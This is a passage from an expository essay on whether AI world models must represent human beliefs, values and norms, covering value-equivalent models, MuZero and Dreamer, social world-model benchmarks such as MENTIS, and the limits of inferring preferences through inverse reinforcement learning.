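Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition that uses policies and value functions. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A value function, v, gives each state a number, usually the total reward an agent can expect from there on. Like reward, "value" in this sense need not reflect what people care about. For example, a chess position has a high value if the program is likely to win from it.

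Planning programs improve their estimates of value with a calculation called a Bellman update:

T[v](s) = E[R(s,a) + γ · v(s')]

The policy supplies the action a, the model supplies the reward R(s,a) and the next state s', and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. In words, a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possibilities. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets, however much they differ otherwise.

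After a nudge, the mug at the edge of the table stays put with probability 0.2, falls and survives with probability 0.1, and breaks with probability 0.7. Its owner minds only if it breaks, so the three outcomes are worth 0, 0 and −10 to her. Leaving out discounting and the immediate reward, the update is 0.7 × (−10) = −7. A cruder model, in which the mug stays put with probability 0.3 and otherwise breaks, also gives −7, so either model serves her purposes. A neighbour downstairs minds the noise of anything hitting the floor, so for the neighbour the outcomes are worth 0, −1 and −1. With these values, the true model gives −0.8 and the crude one gives −0.7. Only the true probabilities give the correct update for both people, because the owner's value function fixes the chance of breaking at 0.7 and the neighbour's fixes the chance of falling at 0.8.

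Grimm and colleagues proved that this happens in general. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, an equivalent model can still differ from the true one in at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) ways. For 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, this limit is 400 with no value functions and drops by 40 with each one added. At ten it reaches zero, and only the perfect model is left. A model with fewer uses can therefore leave out more. In experiments on simple tasks, such as moving between four rooms, the researchers restricted the capacity of their models. Those trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than those trained to match the transitions, and the advantage was greatest under the tightest restrictions.

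A perfect model in this sense is perfect only for the states on the designer's list. If the list doesn't distinguish an heirloom mug from a spare one, no value function defined on it can either. Aronowitz argues in *Locating values in the space of possibilities* that human beings also divide the world into coarse states and options, and that this division is part of the basis of valuing, not just a reflection of values we already have. Someone who never noticed where a mug came from could hardly treasure it for having been their father's. If Aronowitz is right, purposes shape models, but models also limit which purposes anyone can have.

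The set of equivalent models doesn't always shrink to one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) considers models that only have to predict long-run values correctly for one fixed reward function. Several different models can do this for every possible policy, because each may ignore anything that never affects the reward. If a robot's reward depends only on how much crockery breaks, its model can ignore whether a mug is an heirloom or a spare, however the robot handles the mugs. That difference becomes worth modeling when somebody's reward depends on it.

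### Where existing systems put reward

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system of this kind. It turns a board or screen into a hidden list of numbers and updates the list for each move it considers (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). At every step it predicts the reward (in chess, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), the long-run value and the move its own search would choose. Training corrects only these three predictions, so the hidden numbers need not match the real board or contain enough information to redraw it. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

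Specialising a model in this way can make it less useful for planning. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on three simple control problems and games, then used its model to predict the results of various policies. The predictions became less accurate as the policies became less like those that had produced the training data, which limited how much MuZero could improve by planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes models of this general type as deliberately misspecified, because they predict value correctly even where they are wrong about what the agent will observe.

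The Dreamer agents also predict reward inside the world model, but they learn much more about their surroundings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version whose world model predicts rewards and reconstructs the images or other inputs it receives. A separate network, the critic, estimates long-run value, and another chooses actions. To find out which signals the model learned from, the researchers blocked either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping its representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, which is the same for every task.

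In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the world model of their agent, Dreamer 4, on video without any reward, and added a reward predictor afterwards. The reward predictor can read the model's representations, but the task cannot directly influence what the model predicts. If it could, the model might come to expect diamonds in the video game Minecraft just because the task was to find them. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

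Dreamer 4 shows that a model can learn a great deal before anyone gives it a task. Its designers still had to choose the recordings and decide what counts as an error. An error measure that treats all pixels alike gives more weight to a blank wall than to a crack in a mug. That choice also shapes the model, but much less than a reward does, and it is hard to see as an expression of what anyone cares about.

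Yann LeCun's proposed design separates prediction from valuation more thoroughly. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the world model simulates what is relevant to the task, and a separate cost module predicts the agent's discomfort as a single number. The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost and a critic. Engineers fix the intrinsic cost in advance, for example to penalise damage to the agent, and training cannot change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and treats changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people.

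In this design, the part of the system that evaluates outcomes includes norms. The world model must include them too, because it still has to predict that a guest will apologise for breaking a mug.

Working systems in this tradition often have much simpler costs. The robot receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of various sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose result looks most like the picture. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a basic method that compares 256 patches of the image and weights them equally, so a patch of bare table counts as much as a patch of mug. The paper proposes learning a better cost while leaving the world model unchanged. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) changes the world model instead. It trains the model's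 representations so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, which significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. LeCun co-wrote this paper, so even he doesn't insist on strictly separating the world model from the cost.

A reward predictor predicts whatever signal the designer has chosen. If a robot loses one point for each broken mug, an accurate predictor returns −1 for both the woman's spare mug and her father's mug, although losing her father's would matter far more to her. But if she supplies the reward herself by pressing a button when she is pleased, the predictor must predict her approval, which makes it a rough model of her values.

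### What an agent must know to reach many goals

The examples so far involve models that engineers built on purpose. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. This counts against Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such models.

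The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a box, and we want to know the probability P that the ball lands inside. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then land at most k of its next 100 throws, or press the right button and then land more than k. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed. It presses the right button when k is low and the left button when k is high, and if it switches at about k = 70, P is about 0.7. We can recover the whole transition function by repeating this procedure for every state and action.

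Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, for all goals with up to n steps. The error in the extracted probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth when n is 100 and about 0.02 when n is 1,000. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models. The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, and the agent can still be badly wrong about the relative chances of rare events. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of that kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

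The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses the related problem of recovering an agent's internal model from its policy, its reward and its estimates of how good each action is.

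Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes both leave the reward function out of the environment and give the agent its goals from outside, as lists of states to reach or actions to take. A robot could put mugs wherever we asked, in any order, without modeling why we wanted them there. Whether it has learned anything about human values depends on what the states contain. If they cover only objects, the theorem guarantees only a model of the physical world. If they also include "the owner is upset", and the robot can handle long sequences of goals that involve upsetting and calming her, it must have learned how likely its actions are to upset her.

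The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can always try again. The robot can fetch the ball and throw it again, but it can't restore the father's mug once it is broken. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a world where things can be lost for good, and people value many things partly because they are irreplaceable.

### From purposes to human values

A purpose can determine what a limited model keeps without being represented in the model. So even if every limited model depends on a purpose, and purposes come from what people care about, it doesn't follow that every model must represent human values. In the one-bit example, the penalties of 1 and 10 determine which fact the warehouse robot stores, but the robot doesn't store the penalties. Its memory contains the word "left" and nothing about who wanted the mug or why. Similarly, the map of the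 London Underground shows the order of the stations and distorts the distances because passengers mainly need to know where to change trains, but it doesn't represent passengers or their needs.

A model may also serve the purposes of someone other than the people it affects. A delivery company that wants fast robots might train a model that predicts kerbs and traffic lights very well but leaves out whether residents mind having robots on the pavement. What the model leaves out depends on the company's priorities, not the residents'.

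A limited model should still keep information about what people value if mistakes about it would be serious enough and common enough in the model's uses. The household robot should store whether the mug is an heirloom, which is a fact about what the mug means to someone. A machine that tests packaging has no reason to store this. The case for keeping such information is stronger for a general-purpose robot that works among people, because its designers can't list its tasks in advance, and any of those tasks might depend on something that somebody cares about. This supports the third step of the argument for values in world models, but only for some models, and the reason is their purpose rather than an ideal of completeness.

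Even then, we need to know whose values the model represents and where they are in the system. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes an agent's value function from its world model's picture of that function. The value function scores possible plans and so determines what the agent does. In Byrnes's view, it is separate from the world model, which may include a picture of it, just as a person may have a mental image of their arm. Byrnes thinks a fish probably has the function without the picture. Adult humans have both, and the picture can be wrong, as when a man sincerely predicts that he would turn down a promotion but then takes it.

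On a rival view, values are hidden variables inside the world model, which the agent estimates and then acts on. Byrnes objects that something would have to connect the right variable to the agent's decisions, and asks how that could happen, particularly if the world model contains no variable that looks like a value function. Defenders can suppose that this part of the model has some built-in structure, but they would have to specify it.

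Byrnes treats a model of the woman's values as separate from both the robot's own value function and the robot's model of that function. Engineers could add a model of her values to the robot's world model without changing how the robot scores its plans, or change the scoring without adding that model. If they penalise the robot for mishandling any mug with a particular label, its world model will learn to track the labels, but it may still predict nothing about how the woman will react when one of those mugs breaks.

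## Why predicting people calls for their beliefs, wants and norms

A robot that shares a kitchen with people has to predict what they will do, if only because they move things. In an example from Fei and Zhao, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will look in the cabinet, because the mug is there. She instead looks where she left it, because she believes it is still there.

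Fei and Zhao's argument here is the same one that applied to the two falling mugs. An objects-only model gets the same input whether or not she saw the move, so it must make the same prediction. Suppose she opens the cabinet 95% of the time if she saw the move and 5% of the time if she didn't, and the two cases are equally common (these numbers are invented). The model can then do no better than predict the cabinet with 50% probability every time, however much data it has. The argument also applies to a model that records only her wish for tea, which would have no information about whether she could reach the cabinet.

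How much this proves depends on what the model records. Laplace's demon has a description of the world that includes her brain, so the two situations never look alike to it. Even a film of the whole morning shows which way she was facing. Fei and Zhao describe a mental state as a compact summary of the history that matters for what a person does next, and a model with limited memory needs summaries.

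### How minds and physical events affect each other

The second step in the argument for values in world models is that people act on values and norms. Zhang and colleagues add that these actions shape much of the physical world. A physical model can predict a ball's path once it is in the air, but the force of the throw depends on whether the thrower is playing or angry. Cars obey mechanics, but where they will be in ten minutes depends mostly on where their drivers want to go and which traffic rules they follow. Physical events also change people. For example, a shortage can weaken habits of cooperation or start a conflict. We also learn what others feel largely from their faces and gestures.

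Zhang and colleagues therefore want a single transition function for a joint state that covers the environment, each person's body, beliefs and goals, and each person's relationship to every other. Ten people have 90 such relationships, counting each direction separately because Ann may trust Bob without Bob trusting Ann. The rules that link these variables are also less stable than physical laws. Whether a promise increases trust, for example, depends on the culture, how the two people have treated each other before, and whether the promise seems sincere.

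This is a position paper without experiments. Its examples make a good case that forecasting traffic requires information about drivers, but they don't show that one model has to hold everything. Yue and colleagues deliberately keep the physical and mental models separate, and treat the physical one as more fundamental because its laws don't depend on anyone's experience. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) also defines a mental world model separately, as an AI agent's representation of the mental states of its users or of other agents. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* leaves open whether one mathematical model can describe both. The argument from completeness holds either way, because it requires only that the complete model include information about people somewhere, and that this information and the physical predictions can affect each other.

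### Four kinds of law

The four kinds of world in the survey *Agentic World Modeling* differ in the laws that predictions have to respect.

| Laws | What they consist of | Example of a bad prediction | How to check a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Gravity, friction, contact between objects | One object passes through another | Compare it with a physics engine |
| Digital | The rules of programs, websites and networks | An app calls a function that doesn't exist | Run the program |
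| Social | Beliefs, goals, norms, institutions | Someone breaks a promise and nothing follows | None named |
| Scientific | Mechanisms that researchers have to discover | A molecule takes an impossible shape | Compare it with measurements |

Most real settings mix several kinds. A self-driving car, for instance, has to respect both friction and the customs of other drivers.

According to the survey, social laws are set apart by being both reflexive and normative. They are reflexive because people's beliefs about a situation change it. If enough drivers believe that petrol stations are about to run dry, they all fill their tanks and the stations do run dry. Social laws are normative because shared conventions about what should happen affect what does happen. A model that leaves out the convention of keeping promises won't predict people's anger when somebody breaks a promise.

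### What a safety check would have to forecast

Worden wants a safety check in which a world model can veto harmful actions. This check could catch many of a household robot's dangers with physics alone, but it couldn't do so for a chatbot, his main example. People tend to attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation, so the check has to predict how a user will interpret a reply, and it should detect when a user seems to be in a dangerous state of mind.

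Worden is pessimistic about how well anyone could model society. Physicists can say where Newton's mechanics applies (at speeds far below that of light), and there a few assumptions explain many observations. Theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits, rest on more assumptions and seldom predict what people will do. He suggests that a model of society should instead give wide ranges of probability, which would make the safety check more cautious. If engineers block every action that might have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, they will allow an action when a physical model puts its risk at 1 or 2 in 10,000, but block it when a social model can only place the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50.

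There is a strong case for including people in a model used as a safety check, because a model that leaves them out misses most of the consequences it is meant to check. But forecasting what people will do may not be possible, and a check that blocks nearly everything would also be of little use.

### Mental World Modeling, step by step

Fei and Zhao built a system called MENTIS to test whether representing people's minds improves predictions. It uses written instructions to lead an existing language model through a fixed series of steps, without training the model for the task.

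One of their stories is about two students, Amy and Lisa. Amy wants to finish a painting tonight. Earlier in the week, Lisa asked her not to move her sports gear without asking first. Now Lisa has dropped her bag on the chair at Amy's desk, where it hides the drawing board, and says she thought Amy had finished painting for the day. Amy comes in with her hands full. The system has to choose Amy's next action from six options. One is to ask Lisa to move the bag, and another is to move it herself while Lisa stands nearby.

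1. The system converts the story into a joint state. The physical half includes the bag, the chair and Amy's full hands. The mental half includes Amy's goal, Lisa's false belief that the painting is finished, and the rule about the gear.
2. It works out Amy's partial view. She can hear Lisa's remark but can't see the drawing board, so its exact position must not appear in her view.
3. It divides each option into a physical action and a meaning. The distinction matters because the same words, such as "leave now", can be an order or a joke.
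4. It predicts the next joint state for each of the six options. The chair ends up clear whether Lisa or Amy moves the bag, but if Amy does it, she breaks the rule and hurts the friendship.
5. It scores each predicted future for physical plausibility, for consistency with Amy's beliefs and goals, and for social appropriateness. It can also veto an option as unsafe or illegal.
6. A fixed rule picks the option with the highest score.

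The fourth step uses a transition function with two factors. If p is the physical state, m the mental state, and the action has a physical part a_p and a meaning a_m, then

P(p', m' | p, m, a) = P(p' | p, m, a_p) · P(m' | p, m, a_p, a_m).

The first factor includes the mental state because other people's goals affect what happens physically, as when Lisa decides whether to move her bag. It doesn't include the meaning of the action, because a wish to comfort someone has no physical effect until the person expresses it in a word or gesture.

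Both factors start from the same current state, but neither uses the other's result. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can go wrong. Suppose a button opens a door half the time, and a colleague is watching the door. If a system predicts the door and the colleague's belief independently, then in half of its predicted futures the colleague is wrong about whether the door is open, despite watching it. Predicting the door first, and then the belief given what the door did, avoids this error. Likewise, a model should predict that a woman grieves for her father's mug only in futures where the mug breaks.

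### The test on 448 scenes

Fei and Zhao tested MENTIS on 448 invented scenes: 320 written stories, 100 told in images and 28 in video with sound. They ran it with eight language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared it with simpler ways of using the same models. They report an F1 score averaged over the six answer letters, which in this test is close to the percentage of correct answers.

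| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six rounds of reasoning | 77.9 |
| Free-form notes on the situation, then an answer | 80.3 |
| Structured physical and mental state, then an answer | 82.6 |
| Full system | 87.9 |
| Full system without mental state | 75.8 |
| Full system without physical state | 71.4 |
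| Full system with the two transitions predicted separately | 81.5 |
| Humans | 98.5 |

The full system beat direct answering by 24.6 points, but nearly half of that gain came from step-by-step reasoning alone. The fairer comparison is with the majority vote, which the full system beat by 10 points. Writing down a structured state added 4.7 of those points, and the later steps, which work out the partial view and simulate the options, added the other 5.3. The full system was the best method for all eight models.

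Leaving out the mental state lowered performance by 12.1 points. This result bears most directly on whether a model of people needs their beliefs, wants and norms, but it has two weaknesses. First, Fei and Zhao removed beliefs, goals, emotions, values and norms all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Perhaps beliefs accounted for most of the drop. Second, they removed the information by hiding it from the part of the system that scores the options, which was designed to have it. Leaving out the physical state in the same way lowered performance even more, by 16.5 points, and left the system worse than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of each loss may therefore come from disabling a system designed to use both.

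Results by kind of scene are available for only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On scenes about risks and norms, it scored 70.0 with direct answers, 78.0 with step-by-step reasoning and 89.7 with the full system. With only 51 such scenes, the gain from direct answers to the full system is about ten more correct answers. The gain was larger on the 213 scenes about relations between people, from 66.5 to 92.9, and smallest on scenes about objects and resources, from 74.0 to 88.0. We would expect this pattern if the mental half of the state were helping.

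Fei and Zhao also replaced some of the system's intermediate steps with correct versions prepared by human annotators. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system scored 90.7. Correct partial views raised this to 92.4, correct starting states to 93.5 and correct transitions to 94.2. With all four steps corrected, the score was 97.0, close to the human level. Fei and Zhao conclude that the system's main weakness is predicting how a situation will change. They may be right, but a correct transition also contains part of the answer. If the annotators have written that Amy will break a rule and damage a friendship by moving the bag, the system has little left to infer.

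### Likely actions and best actions

The task is to select the person's most likely next action. But the answer key contains what the annotators considered the "uniquely defensible best action", and the question about Amy is what she should do. The most likely action may not be the best one. A tired student might well push the bag off the chair, whatever she had agreed to earlier in the week. Nobody can check what Amy would do, because she is fictional.

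The human score of 98.5 therefore shows that people agree with the annotators about the best option, but not that people in such situations choose it. The scoring step has the same problem, because it rewards socially appropriate behaviour and can rule out illegal acts. This would suit a system that gives advice, but a forecaster that ruled out illegal acts could never predict a theft, even when the thief's intentions were obvious. The test mixes predicting what people do with judging what they ought to do, and the judgements follow the conventions of its authors and annotators, as Fei and Zhao acknowledge.

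The choice of scenes matters too. Many come from earlier tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others, and the wrong options are often wrong because they conflict with someone's belief, intention or norm. The test shows that mental variables help in scenes that depend on them, but it can't measure how common such scenes are. Fei and Zhao accept that a controller that only closes a robot's fingers around a cup doesn't need these variables.

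Finally, the language models themselves worked out from the text that Lisa held a false belief and that her rule still applied. The experiment is therefore evidence that a language model makes better use of such information once it has written it down. If anything, it suggests that language models have this information rather than lack it.

Video models are a better test of what a model of visible scenes leaves out. *MindWorldBench* (2026) gives image-to-video systems a starting picture and a person's mental state, then changes the mental state and checks whether the person in the video acts differently. The systems responded to these changes, but unreliably. They were generally better at keeping the visible scene intact than at showing an action that fitted the person's mental state.

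### Keeping track of who knows what

In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on existing sets of questions about what people believe. Their system rewrites a story as a structured record that lists, for each moment, the state of the surroundings and what each person observes, thinks and does. A language model is then given both the story and the record to answer the questions.

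The benefit varied a lot. On ToMi, a set of simple stories in which people move objects while others are away, the record raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 95.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 98.5%. FANToM is harder. It uses long conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. The record raised o1's score on FANToM from 41.5% to 62.3%. When Zhou and colleagues examined 64 wrong answers on another set, they traced about 80% to mistakes in the record. In one case, a woman called Amelia left a garden before someone moved a persimmon from a basket to a bucket, but the record listed her as seeing the move.

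Zhou and colleagues also let language models use predictions of this kind in conversation. In SOTOPIA, a role-playing test, two characters talk to each other, and each receives a score from 0 to 10 for achieving its private goals. A model drafted a reply, predicted how the reply would change the social situation, and then revised the draft. This helped in most cases, but Llama 4 Maverick, for example, did worse with predictions from o1. The gains were larger when the characters' goals conflicted, as when they haggled over trading a television for a laptop. Predicting more accurately what someone wants is useful for gaining an advantage over them as well as for helping them.

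SocialDreamer extends this method by keeping several hypotheses about what is on other people's minds. Suppose a guest has broken a mug and the system gives a 50% probability to the hypothesis that its owner treasured it. The guest remarks that it was only a mug. The system assigns a probability of 0.8 to the owner giving him a cold look if she treasured the mug, and 0.1 if she didn't. If she gives him one, the probability that she treasured it rises to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 89%. (These probabilities are invented, and a cold look can have other causes.) The system revises its beliefs about what somebody cares about by the same rule that a robot uses to find out about a hidden crack. On the harder SOTOPIA scenarios, SocialDreamer scored 4.49, compared with 3.58 for the method of Zhou and colleagues and 3.44 for the same language model with neither method.

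### Could a model predict people without representing their minds?

Many forecasts of people's behaviour don't take into account what those people think. A supermarket can predict ice cream sales from the temperature and the day of the week, and a city can predict rush-hour traffic from last month's counts. A sceptic may also point to o1's 95.2% on ToMi, achieved without a separate record of anybody's beliefs. If a system can predict behaviour directly from past behaviour and circumstances, mental variables seem optional.

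The o1 result shows that a system can do well without an explicit list of beliefs, but the system may still represent beliefs in some other form. Sun and colleagues' design allows for this, since the mental state can be a description in words or a set of unlabelled learned numbers. Fei and Zhao suggest testing a system by changing one belief or norm and checking whether the predictions change as they should. For a language model, we could replace the sentence "she bought the mug last year" with "her father drank his tea from it" and keep the rest of the story the same. If the model then predicts grief instead of indifference, it has information about what she values, in whatever form.

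A stronger objection is that a full record of past events would make mental variables unnecessary. This is plausible for the woman's beliefs about where her mug is, since a kitchen camera could show whether she saw someone move it. It is less plausible for wants and norms, because the events that shaped them may have happened years ago and somewhere else. A new household robot has no footage of the woman's father drinking tea from the mug. It has to infer from what she does and says now that the mug matters to her, and it needs some way to store that conclusion.

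Such a conclusion is also useful in situations very different from the ones it came from. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) models a 2017 experiment in which infants watched a character approach two targets. The character jumped over a low wall but refused a medium one to reach the first target, and jumped over the medium wall but refused a high one to reach the second. When the character then had to choose between the targets, the infants expected it to choose the second, which it had made more effort to reach. The model makes the same prediction by joining a program for the character's body with one for its mind. It infers the character's preference from its effort, then uses that preference to predict the choice. A system that had learned only how high the character jumps would have no basis for predicting which target the character would pick.

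This suggests that a forecaster can leave people's minds out when past data already reflect their tastes and those tastes stay roughly the same, as in the supermarket's sales forecast. The third step of the argument, that a complete model must represent values and norms, is therefore too strong if it requires separate, labelled variables for every prediction about people. It is much more convincing if it requires only information about beliefs, wants and norms, in whatever form, wherever differences in them lead to different behaviour.

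Norms can also change for a whole country at once. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Workers had prepared the signs and junctions, but the cars, the drivers and the mechanics of driving were the same as the day before. A model trained only on the earlier paths of Swedish cars would have predicted that almost all of them would keep driving on the left.

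## Why predicting behaviour does not settle what people value

A model that tracks people's beliefs, wants and norms may predict their behaviour very well. But even if it never made a wrong prediction, it might not reveal what they value, because different values can produce exactly the same behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns which actions earn the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for the inferred reward function. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled pilot can use one that doesn't match the pilot's intentions, as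 long as the machine flies well. But the reward function must be correct if the goal is to learn what the pilot cares about.

The program also needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. In a common version, a person to whom cake is worth c and salad is worth s takes the cake with probability

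e^(βc) / (e^(βc) + e^(βs)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1, someone who takes the cake 73% of the time values it 1 unit more than the salad, and someone who takes it 88% of the time values it 2 units more.

Without such an assumption, the observer can infer very little about values from behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

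### Cake or salad

Suppose a woman's canteen offers cake and salad, and she takes the cake every day. She may prefer cake and choose rationally. She may prefer salad but always choose the option she likes less. Or she may have no preference and take the cake out of habit.

| How she chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Predicted choice | What a helpful friend would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
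| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Picks the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Cake | Salad |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem arises whatever a person does. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, meaning what the person does in every situation. Every reward function fits every policy under some planner, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the rewards are, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

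Watching her for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. We could follow her to other canteens or pay her to switch, but all three explanations can be extended to cover whatever she does. If we give a reward of 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, a planner that picks the highest immediate reward will reproduce her behaviour exactly. If we reverse the rewards, a planner that picks the lowest will do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so has nothing more to learn by watching.

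The explanations have different implications for anyone who wants to help her, and a helper can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the right pair. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

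The perverse planner passes this test easily. A programmer can turn the rational explanation into the perverse one by replacing "highest" with "lowest" and putting a minus sign in front of the rewards, which adds only a few characters. The same method works on any explanation, however realistic, so a correct account of what someone wants always has a counterpart that is about as simple but reverses all of that person's preferences.

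The explanation that the woman is a creature of habit is always among the simplest. Any explanation that fits her must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The habit explanation adds only a reward of zero to that shortest program.

A believable explanation would probably be longer. Perhaps she wants to be healthy but gives in when the cake is at eye level, especially after a bad morning. A program would have to specify how strongly each of these affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann use anchoring as an example of the difficulty. Anchoring is a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate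 than for wine.

This last part is a conjecture, and somebody may yet find a short formula for human irrationality. Even then, the mirror image would still be a problem. The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long, though they would already have to know the answer to do so.

We already know that nobody who can read a menu would reliably pick what they like least. We didn't learn this from the woman's choices, which fit the perverse planner perfectly.

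Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is only partly right. "She prefers salad" is an "is" claim, because it describes the woman and doesn't say what is good. But if she always takes cake, we have to call her choices mistakes to conclude that she prefers salad, which requires a standard of how she ought to choose, given what she wants.

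### What choices reveal if we know how someone plans

Observers can learn much more if they know the planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much various kinds of evidence reveal about a reward function, given unlimited data and a correct model of the person. If the woman never makes mistakes, her choices show that she prefers cake but not how strongly. If she is noisily rational and her mistakes follow the assumed formula, their frequency also shows how strongly she prefers it, because she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

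Even then, some ambiguity remains. One kind is mostly harmless. Leaving out discounting, we can add a reward of 5 for entering the canteen and a penalty of 5 for leaving it without changing anything the woman does. In general, we can choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and replace the reward R(s,a,s') with

R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ discounts the future, and the same behaviour will still be best.

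Two hypotheses about what a person values can make the same predictions until her surroundings change. Suppose a woman can reach the kettle by squeezing past a table, which will knock a mug to the floor with a 0.7 chance of breaking it, or by walking round the table, which takes effort equivalent to a loss of 3. On one hypothesis, she loses 10 if the mug breaks. On another, she loses 7 whenever she squeezes past, whether or not it breaks. The expected loss from squeezing past is 7 on both hypotheses, so both predict that she walks round. If she then lays a thick carpet, the chance of breakage falls to 0.1. The expected loss is now 1 on the first hypothesis and still 7 on the second, so the first predicts that she squeezes past and the second that she walks round.

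Skalse and Abate proved that for all the standard models of planning, no amount of data from one environment can guarantee a reward function that works in another, however slightly the two differ. Data from several environments can help, as the carpet does here. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, if the environments differ enough, the learned rewards will transfer to new environments even though some ambiguity remains. But that proof doesn't address the choice between rational and perverse planners.

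A slightly wrong model of planning can also lead to very wrong conclusions. Suppose cake is worth 1 to the woman now, and salad brings a health benefit worth h tomorrow. If she discounts tomorrow by half, she takes the cake as long as h is below 2. An observer who thinks she discounts tomorrow by only a tenth will conclude that h is below 1.11, and so may greatly underestimate how much she cares about her health. Skalse and Abate proved that in the worst case even a tiny error about discounting can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. Such cases may be rare, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which better models of human irrationality reduced the errors. But they don't expect any model to be free of such errors, because human planning is so complicated.

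People also change as they gain experience. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), most methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone who started work last week may be taking the cake only because she hasn't tried the salad yet.

### Regret and other normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which rewards people are likely to have. A normative assumption favours one pair of planner and reward over another even though both produce the same behaviour. For example, assuming that people are noisily rational rules out the perverse planner.

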